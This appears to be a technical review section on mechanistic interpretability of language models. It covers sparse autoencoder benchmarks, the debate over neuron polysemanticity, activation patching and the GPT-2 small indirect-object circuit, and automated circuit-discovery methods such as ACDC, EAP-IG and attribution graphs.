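Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

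When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features (BatchTopK found 3). TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. A second experiment used frequencies closer to those in real text, with the most common features appearing in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

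An autoencoder with 32 directions for every dimension can reconstruct well with the wrong ones, because many different sets of 20 add up to roughly the same activation. But this was a hard test. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 0.1, so 19 other active features add noise of about 0.1 × √19 ≈ 0.44 to the reading of a feature whose strength is about 1. Still, TopK's near-perfect score in the first experiment shows that the features could be found.

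*SynthSAEBench* is less crowded and more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Some features are correlated, and some form hierarchies, where a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their autoencoders only 4,096 latents, reasoning that real models probably have more features than any autoencoder has latents. They treated each latent as a detector for the planted feature it matched best and scored it by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best design, Matryoshka, peaked at an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974.

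The labels here are the planted features, so a mismatch between human concepts and the model's concepts cannot explain the gap. That weakens Marks's defence, at least for current autoencoders. The probes had the advantage of labels, and training rewards an autoencoder with one latent for every four features for mixing them. But autoencoders for real language models also lack labels and have fewer latents than features.

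The benchmark again shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. One design, matching pursuit, picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. It explained more variance than any other design but matched the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved even though it matched the features less well. They conclude that autoencoders struggle even when every feature is a single direction, so failures on language models need not mean that the linear representation hypothesis is wrong. Real models may pose further difficulties, such as the circle of weekdays, which no single direction can capture.

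### Comparisons with random directions and random networks

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, but researchers can check whether an autoencoder beats one that was prevented from learning properly. Korznikov and colleagues trained several such baselines on Gemma-2-2B. One kept the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another kept the encoder weights at theirs. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let the decoder directions move only while their cosine similarity with the starting values stayed at 0.8 or more. The table gives the main comparison. Causal editing means swapping latents to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about it.

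| Test | Fully trained | Constrained baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results count against the tests, but the best baseline could learn more than the word "random" suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that starting point, far more than expected by chance in 2,304 dimensions. The baseline's encoder could also learn when each latent should be active. The stricter baselines did worse on several tests. Freezing the decoder reduced explained variance to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Sparse probing was the worst test at separating the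 baselines from fully trained autoencoders. At one sparsity setting, an autoencoder with a frozen decoder matched the fully trained one at 0.70. Some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with almost any property by chance.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model read descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder and judged which highlighted tokens fitted them. The AUROC curves for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in smaller models. Scores fell close to chance only when Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random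 embedding.

A transformer with random weights still carries the identity of each word through its layers, as the probing experiments on untrained networks also found. A latent that responds only to "walk" is therefore easy to describe correctly, even though the transformer was never trained. Heap and colleagues could tell trained and random transformers apart by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, which an average interpretability score does not show. The spread grew with depth in trained models, while most latents in random ones stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

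### Which benchmarks track quality

Designers of autoencoders use SAEBench, a standard set of tests, to choose between variants, so an unreliable test can lead them to choose a worse one. To check six of these tests, Chanin repeated each with new random seeds, tracked its scores during training and, where possible, compared them with the true quality of 35 autoencoders trained on *SynthSAEBench*.

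Two tests did badly. Spurious correlation removal automates the experiment on professions and gender. It trains a biased classifier, ablates the latents most associated with the unwanted property and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin built an artificial autoencoder that reported the planted features perfectly, but this test ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents ablated, better autoencoders tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64). Targeted probe perturbation checks whether ablating the latents for one class leaves other classes unaffected. At its usual setting, its scores had no correlation with true quality. When the tests ablated 500 latents, scores on both fell as training went on.

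The 113-dataset version of sparse probing was the most reliable test, though it still had trouble distinguishing variants of the same autoencoder design. A difference of 0.004 in one-latent accuracy between two autoencoders is enough to exceed the noise from reseeding, compared with 0.031 for spurious correlation removal with ten latents. But sparse probing also saturates. On the synthetic data, nearly every autoencoder reached 99 per cent accuracy on single features with 16 latents, although the average match between their directions and the planted ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

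Autoencoders trained on the same model can find different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 5 million tokens were enough to bring reconstruction close to the reference, but only 2 per cent of the features had a close match in it. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. More data would not necessarily bring this to 100 per cent, because Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30 per cent of their features. A researcher who finds a "deception" latent should therefore check that it reappears in another training run before treating it as part of the model.

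### Are single neurons legible after all?

The case for autoencoders began with the observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Liu, Miao and colleagues still start from the premise that such neurons are widespread in language models in their method *NeuronScope* (January 2026).

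In October 2026, Nick Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view while at OpenAI. The essay proposes, as a working hypothesis, that networks do not usually pack unrelated concepts into a neuron and that most neurons are legible with good tools. On this reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

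Part of the evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer originally had almost no neurons that people could interpret. After the architecture was changed to help deep layers learn, while the size and training data stayed the same, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions did not mix unrelated things either, but they were coarser. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had several for different kinds. If superposition caused the mixing, one would expect more of it in the smaller networks.

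For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The audits examined neuron poles, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. OpenAI's 2023 automated study, which Cammarata started, had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons extending from one pattern to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

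The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as one job for a neuron and how much weak activity is included, as Cammarata acknowledges. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Auditors have to judge whether these are offshoots of one concept or separate concepts, and a generous auditor could connect almost any two things after seeing them together. Heap and colleagues' control would help, with the same auditors labelling neurons from a trained network and a random one without being told which was which.

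Other researchers objected soon after the essay appeared. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

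*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. These results give some independent support to the claim that neurons can be useful units for explaining a behaviour, but they don't show that each neuron has a single meaning.

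Even if a network's neurons were hard to interpret, that would not prove superposition, as Barez and colleagues cautioned. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes one alternative, in which a network stores its features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. Being able to interpret the neurons would also not be enough to interpret the residual stream. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special status, but the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so researchers would still need to find directions in it with probes or autoencoders.

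## Finding a circuit by patching activations

Probes and autoencoders can show what an activation contains, but not which heads and MLPs produced it or which later ones act on it. To find those, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another and see how the answer changes. They start with a narrow behaviour whose right answer is a single token, because they can't score something as vague as "understanding grammar". Programs now do much of the searching, but the best-known circuit is still one that Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced by hand in GPT-2 small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022).

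### Two prompts and a score

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ only in the thing to be traced. For example:

- **Clean:** "Aunt Sally saw Uncle Tom. Aunt", which the model should continue with "Sally".
- **Corrupted:** "Uncle Sally saw Aunt Tom. Aunt", which it should continue with "Tom".

Both prompts have seven tokens, with the names in the same places, and only the two titles are swapped. A convenient metric, m, is the logit of "Sally" minus the logit of "Tom". Suppose m is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one.

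Researchers run the clean prompt and save its activations. They then run the corrupted prompt, overwrite one head's output at one position with the saved value, and let the later layers compute as usual. The normalised effect, in the form used by *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), is

effect = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted).

If the patch raises m from −3 to 1.5, the effect is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch left m unchanged, and 1 means it restored m to its clean value. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each of the seven positions takes 1,008 runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with coarser patches, such as the whole residual stream, and moving to single heads later.

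Researchers prefer the logit difference, m, to the probability of the right answer because what a component adds to the residual stream changes m by nearly the same amount whatever the other components do. The resulting change in probability depends on where m starts. If "Sally" is the right answer and "Tom" is the only alternative, raising m by 2 takes the probability of "Sally" from 27 to 73 per cent when m starts at −1, but only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent when it starts at 4.

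The logit difference can mislead too. A patch that only removes the model's preference between the names brings m to 0, which counts as an effect of 3 / 6 = 0.5 even though the patch has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two logits separately. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds two controls. One patches the same heads from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens, and the other patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. The study attributes an effect to the circuit only if it is larger than the effects of both controls.

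### The induction head, and restoring versus removing

An induction head completes a repeated pair, so after A B … A it predicts B. As in the earlier "Aunt Sally" example, it depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. On the clean prompt, the previous-token head records "Aunt" at the position of "Sally" and "Uncle" at the position of "Tom". At the final "Aunt", the induction head uses these records to find "Sally" and copy it as the next-token prediction.

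On the corrupted prompt, the two records are swapped and the induction head copies "Tom". Restoring the previous-token head's clean output at both names brings back "Sally", and so does restoring the induction head's clean output at the last position.

Patching can find only components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so a different corrupted prompt can hide half of this circuit. If we swap the names instead of the titles, to get "Aunt Tom saw Uncle Sally. Aunt", the right answer again changes from "Sally" to "Tom". But the previous-token head records the same titles at the same positions in both runs, so patching it has no effect, even though the model could not do the task without it.

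If we instead replace every word of the prompt, restoring the previous-token head is no longer enough, because the last token is not "Aunt" and there is no "Sally" to copy. Restoring the induction head's output still works, since that output already contains the result of the earlier step. In the other direction, copying either head's corrupted output into the clean run breaks the completion. Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring a clean activation denoising, and putting a corrupted one into a clean run noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it. The results can be opposite when an output depends on two components, A and B:

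| How the output depends on A and B | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
| Either is enough | Behaviour returns | No effect |

### What to put in place of a component

Researchers can also remove a component without using a matched corrupted prompt, but they have to replace its output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation with the component's output on another input. Noising is a resample ablation in which the other input is the corrupted prompt.

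Suppose that a head writes 5 along some direction when the right answer is "Mary" and 3 when it is "John". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe a replacement value v by a dose, which we can write as

λ = (v − midpoint) / (clean value − midpoint).

A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the signal for the other answer. Here the midpoint is 4.

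| Replacement | v | λ if "Mary" is right | λ if "John" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, from a "Mary" prompt | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Resample, from a "John" prompt | 3 | −1 | 1 |

In this case, zero ablation adds a strong signal for "John" on every prompt instead of removing the signal. Resampling either changes nothing or reverses the signal, depending on the input drawn. Mean ablation works here, but real prompts do not all share a midpoint. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for an important head in GPT-2 small and found that the dose from mean ablation averaged near 0 but fell outside −1 to 1 on 40 per cent of prompt pairs.

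Mean ablation also keeps any information that is constant across the dataset. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name occurs twice. An average over those sentences would still have shown that a name repeats, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. The choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits, as Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

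### From components to paths

Patching a head changes everything that depends on it, so the result does not show whether the head affects the answer directly or through another head. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates one connection, from a sender to a receiver:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt with the sender's output taken from the corrupted run and every other head frozen at its clean output. Record the input that now reaches the receiver.
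3. Run the clean prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver compute normally, and measure m.

MLPs between the sender and receiver are not frozen, so a path can pass through them. The receiver can be the final residual stream or just the queries, keys or values of a later head. In the induction circuit, we expect a large effect from patching the path from the previous-token head to the induction head's keys, and little effect from patching the previous-token head's direct path to the logits.

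### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used unfinished sentences like "After Mary and John went to the office, John gave a ring to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule that discards the name occurring twice and outputs the other is enough to get this right. Over 100,000 examples generated from 15 templates, the model's logit for the right name exceeded that for the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and was higher 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent for the same model, perhaps because it marks an answer wrong if any third word scores higher, while the 99.3 per cent figure compares only the two names.

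The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record "John" at the token after the first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it was |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same by attending to the token after the first "John" |
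| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry this signal to the last position and turn attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They patched each head's direct path to the output, using activations from a sentence with three random names. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three heads attended to the correct name with an average weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual vector at a name, multiplied it by the head's value and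 output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, scored 98 per cent when the researchers reversed the sign of the matrices.

Next they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". These heads carry two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred. Reversing the name signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99, and reversing both reduced it to −3.16. Reversing the position signal alone produced about two thirds of the full change (4.54 of 6.71), and reversing the name signal alone produced about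 a quarter.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so an earlier component must have written the position of the first "John" there. Patching the paths into their values identified two duplicate token heads and two induction heads, and patching the paths into their keys added three more heads with less distinct attention patterns. Patching the paths into the induction heads' keys then identified the previous token heads. Wang and colleagues also tested these roles on random sequences of 100 tokens, with each sequence repeated once. Most of the heads behaved as expected even though the sequences had no grammar or meaning. For example, heads 5.5 and 6.9 attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token and raised the logit of the token they attended to.

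In the name task, though, these induction heads and the duplicate token heads provide a pointer to the first "John" instead of copying a word. When the researchers patched both types of head with outputs from sentences where the position signal was altered, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce the pointer. They also left the MLPs out of the circuit but kept them running as normal. Removing every MLP after the first layer took the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads cannot do the task alone.

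### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads made up for the loss. The negative name movers opposed the right answer less strongly, and head 10.7 began to support it. Several heads that had contributed little became the main contributors. Wang and colleagues labelled eight of these backup name movers, using an arbitrary cut-off of 2 per cent. Four of the eight resemble ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John".

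Ablating one component at a time can therefore make all of them look unimportant. Suppose that the name movers contribute 3 to the logit difference and that other heads make up 70 per cent of any loss, the figure that Heimersheim and Nanda quote from a study of this effect in another model. Removing only the name movers then lowers the logit difference by 0.9, less than a third of their contribution. Removing only the backup heads may change nothing, because they contribute nothing while the name movers are intact, so they seem to have no role. Removing both groups lowers the logit difference by 3. Path patching finds the name movers because it freezes the other heads, but it misses the backup heads unless researchers remove the name movers and repeat the search.

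### Three criteria for a circuit

Backup heads also make it harder to tell when a circuit is finished. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. Let M be the whole model, and let F(C) be the average logit difference when they mean-ablate every head outside circuit C. The circuit C \ K is C without the heads in K.

**Faithfulness** requires that |F(M) − F(C)| be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's 3.56.

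**Completeness** requires that |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| be small for every subset K of the circuit C. Suppose a model M has two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the task, and researchers find only one. Their circuit is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete, because if they remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, only the model can still do the task.

There are too many subsets to test them all. The difference was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, when Wang and colleagues built subsets step by step to make it as large as possible. The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

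**Minimality** requires that every head v in the circuit matter in some context. For each v there must be a set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. For instance, with all the S-inhibition heads removed, the logit difference was 0.24, and restoring 8.10 alone raised it to 1.01. Every head met this requirement, changing the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value, but the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 raised it only from 0.41 to 0.45.

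A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came even closer to the full model's score, differing by only 0.1. It was much less complete than the larger circuit on random subsets and whole classes, though both did about equally badly on the worst subsets. A circuit that omits some helpful heads and some harmful ones can match the model's score because the omissions cancel, so faithfulness alone cannot show that a circuit is complete.

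Minimality is judged within GPT-2 small, but the task itself needs far fewer heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that a one-layer model with two heads, trained on a symbolic version of the task, reached perfect accuracy. GPT-2 small learned from general text, and the tests on random tokens show that many of the 26 heads in its circuit also have other functions.

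Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the correct name should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while repeating "John" again lowered it to 0.4 per cent. This supports their account, although they concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

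### Later tests of the same circuit

The original study described backup heads as taking over after an ablation, and guessed that dropout during training had made the model robust to losing parts. Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation. They changed the signal of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from a dose of 1 to −1, and measured how much each later head contributed to the right answer. They fitted

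contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the name movers. Heads that switch on in an emergency should stay flat and then jump. Seven of the ten heads tested instead followed a nearly straight line, and γ was negative for all seven. For 11.2 it was −0.127, so removing the name movers' signal raises that head's contribution by 0.127, and reversing the signal raises it by 0.254. On this account, the heads already push against the name movers in the intact model, and an ablation only relieves that push.

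The negative name mover 10.7 had by far the largest coefficient, −0.886. McDougall and colleagues had already found that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress once the name movers are removed. By this measure, most of the apparent repair comes from weaker suppression, and relatively little from backup heads copying the name.

The explanation covers only four of the original eight backup heads. Two others, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded to the intervention, and the remaining two are in the same layer as the altered name movers, so the intervention could not affect them. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that some heads may switch on only after an ablation.

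Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examine another assumption. Researchers who measure a name mover's effect in the intact model often assume that it stays the same after an S-inhibition head changes. Patching one head at a time cannot test this, because the two changes never occur independently in the same run. Kadu and colleagues therefore set both outputs directly and calculated

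T = m(both changed) − m(S-inhibition head changed) − m(name mover changed) + m(neither changed).

If these four values are 0.5, 2.5, 1 and 3, then T = 0, and changing the name mover lowers m by 2 whether or not the other head has changed. In the median run on GPT-2 small, T was 2.62 per cent of the name mover's typical effect, although it was often much larger in individual cases within a run. The joint effect is therefore nearly the sum of the two separate effects, which supports combining the separate measurements. But Kadu and colleagues fixed the name mover's output in every run, so they did not test the circuit's main connection, through which S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend.

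## Automatic circuit search and circuits made of features

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit through many rounds of patching, choosing each experiment by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides this kind of work into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric, then decide which units to treat as the model's parts, and finally patch until they have removed everything the behaviour does not need. The first two steps take judgement, but the patching is mostly repetition, so Conmy and colleagues automated it.

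### Removing edges one at a time

Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the embedding, the heads, the MLPs and the output, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads what it wrote to the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, each edge corresponds to one term in the later node's input. ACDC removes the edge from u to v by giving v the output that u had on a corrupted prompt, while other nodes go on receiving u's normal output. The search goes as follows:

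1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back towards the embedding.
3. For each edge into the current node, remove it, run the prompts, and compute D, the divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned graph.
4. If removing the edge raised D by less than τ, leave it out for good. Otherwise put it back.

D is the average over prompts of

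Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)],

where P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the full model and the pruned graph give to token t. It is zero when the two agree exactly. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, its inputs cannot affect the output, so ACDC removes its incoming edges too.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand in an earlier study. This agreement is encouraging, although the earlier study could contain mistakes.

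The search needs one forward pass over the prompts for every edge. A head's queries, keys and values count as separate receivers, and each has an edge from every earlier component. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a common layout at 7 billion parameters, therefore has about 1.6 million edges. At one second per pass, the search would take 18 days.

The result can also depend on the order of the search. Suppose that either of two edges can carry a signal alone, as with the backup heads. When ACDC removes the first edge, the behaviour survives because the second is still there, so ACDC leaves the first out of the circuit. Removing the second would now destroy the behaviour, so ACDC keeps it. In the opposite order, ACDC would keep the first edge and drop the second. Either way, researchers see one mechanism where the model has two. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order changed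 their results.

ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. If the metric is the logit difference, removing a negative name mover head improves it, so ACDC finds no loss and drops the head. The divergence D counts any change in the predictions as a loss, but even then ACDC recovered the negative name movers only at very small thresholds, which keep many more edges.

### Estimating every edge at once

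Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the thousands of runs with a derivative. Let x_u be the output of u on the clean prompt and x′_u its output on the corrupted one. Patching the edge from u to v in the clean run adds x′_u − x_u to v's input, x_v. If the change is small, the metric m becomes approximately

m(patched) ≈ m(clean) + (x′_u − x_u) · ∂m/∂x_v.

The estimated loss from patching the edge is therefore

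score(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂m/∂x_v,

with the gradient taken at the clean input. A forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the outputs of every component, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every receiver. After that, each edge costs only a dot product, and researchers keep the edges with the largest scores.

The estimate extends a straight line from the clean run, so it fails if the metric bends along the way. Suppose that a neuron with input z lowers the metric when it is active, so that m = 3 − ReLU(z). On the clean prompt z = −1, the neuron is off and m = 3. Patching a certain edge raises z to 2, which turns the neuron on and lowers m to 1, so the edge's true effect is 2. But the ReLU is flat at −1, its gradient there is zero, and

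score = (−1 − 2) × 0 = 0.

A softmax that already gives almost all its weight to one position is nearly flat too, and causes the same problem.

The usual repair is EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over n points on the line from the corrupted input to the clean one:

score(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · (1/n) Σ ∂m/∂x_v, taken at x′_v + (k/n)(x_v − x′_v) for k = 1, …, n.

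With n = 5, the example's z takes the values 1.4, 0.8, 0.2, −0.4 and −1. The gradient of m is −1 at the first three and 0 at the last two, so the average is −0.6 and the score is (−3) × (−0.6) = 1.8. With n = 100, the score is 1.98. As n grows, the score approaches exactly 2, because integrating a derivative along a line gives the total change between its ends.

When several edges enter v, the line changes all their contributions together. In the limit, the scores of those edges add up to the effect of replacing v's whole input, but a single score need not equal the effect of patching that edge alone. For example, suppose m = min(a + b, 1), where a and b arrive along different edges and both fall from 1 to 0 on the corrupted prompt. Patching either edge alone leaves m at 1, so it has no effect, but the two scores must still add up to the effect of patching both, which lowers m to 0.

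| Method | Edge carrying a | Edge carrying b |
|---|---|---|
| Patch each edge alone | 0 | 0 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, many points | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ACDC, testing a first | Dropped | Kept |

EAP-IG gives credit to both edges because m rises along the first half of the line before levelling off. This makes it better for finding backup mechanisms than an accurate estimate of the effect of each single patch.

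Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default among the thirteen search methods in their toolkit. The toolkit also includes EAP-GP, which replaces EAP-IG's straight-line path with one that follows the model's gradients. EAP-GP takes about twice as much computation for the same number of steps, but may help when the straight line crosses long stretches where the gradient is near zero.

### Learning a mask

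Researchers can also let gradient descent choose the circuit. They freeze the model's weights and give each component a mask a between 0 and 1, which mixes its current output x with its corrupted output x′:

output passed on = a x + (1 − a) x′.

They then train the masks to minimise

D + λ × (number of components left on),

and round each mask to 0 or 1. With λ = 0.02, a component is worth keeping only if removing it would raise D by more than 0.02. That resembles ACDC's threshold, but the masks all change together, so training is not committed to decisions it made early on. Redundant components remain a problem, since the penalty favours keeping just one of them.

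Subnetwork probing, an early method of this kind, began in research on probes as a way to find a small part of a network from which a linear probe could still read a linguistic property. To turn it into a search for circuits, Conmy and colleagues removed the probe, trained the masks so that the masked model's predictions matched the full model's, and mixed in corrupted activations instead of zeros. They also ran it on a reset network, which no longer had the trained ability to complete repeated sequences. The masks could still fit the task with zeros and, to some extent, with corrupted activations. They take this as a sign that the method is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

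Edge pruning gives every edge its own mask, so the input to v becomes

Σ [a_uv x_u + (1 − a_uv) x′_u], summed over all earlier components u.

One training step updates all the masks, however many there are, so the method is easier to scale than testing edges one by one. But it needs much more memory, because it keeps every component's output separate instead of adding them into a single stream. IBCircuit, another mask method in Seth and colleagues' toolkit, needs only clean prompts, which is useful for behaviours where nobody can write a natural corrupted version. But the toolkit trains the masks for 1,000 passes through the data by default.

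### Features as nodes

A circuit of heads and MLPs can be hard to interpret even if it is correct. Researchers can know that MLP 9 belongs to the circuit without knowing what it contributes, and the same MLP may compute something quite different on another prompt. Smaller nodes, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder, might make circuits easier to interpret.

Marks and colleagues' sparse feature circuits use them. The method adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error back to its output, so the sum is exactly the original activation h and the analysis still concerns the original model. The attribution score for latent i, with strength zᵢ and direction dᵢ, is then

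(zᵢ − z′ᵢ) (dᵢ · ∂m/∂h),

which is the EAP formula with a latent's contribution in place of a component's output. Integrated gradients work here too. Marks and colleagues used such a circuit to pick out the gender latents in the classifier that guessed people's professions.

An autoencoder describes the activations on either side of an MLP, but the MLP between them still computes something nonlinear. A gradient gives the connection between a latent before it and one after it only near the current input. Transcoders, which Palit and colleagues used to trace probe scores, avoid this by approximating the MLP itself. For an MLP input x,

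zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

MLP(x) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec.

Feature i reads along eᵢ and writes along dᵢ. Through the residual stream, it adds zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) to the input of a later feature j, which reads along eⱼ, apart from the usual rescaling. The strength zᵢ changes from prompt to prompt, but the connection dᵢ · eⱼ is fixed, so researchers can calculate it from the weights. The drawback is that they are studying an approximation of the MLP.

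### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published two companion papers that trace chains of such features. *Circuit Tracing* presents the method on an 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

The first step is to train a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of all the MLPs. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Information that several MLPs would pass along can therefore appear as one feature instead of a long chain of near copies. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

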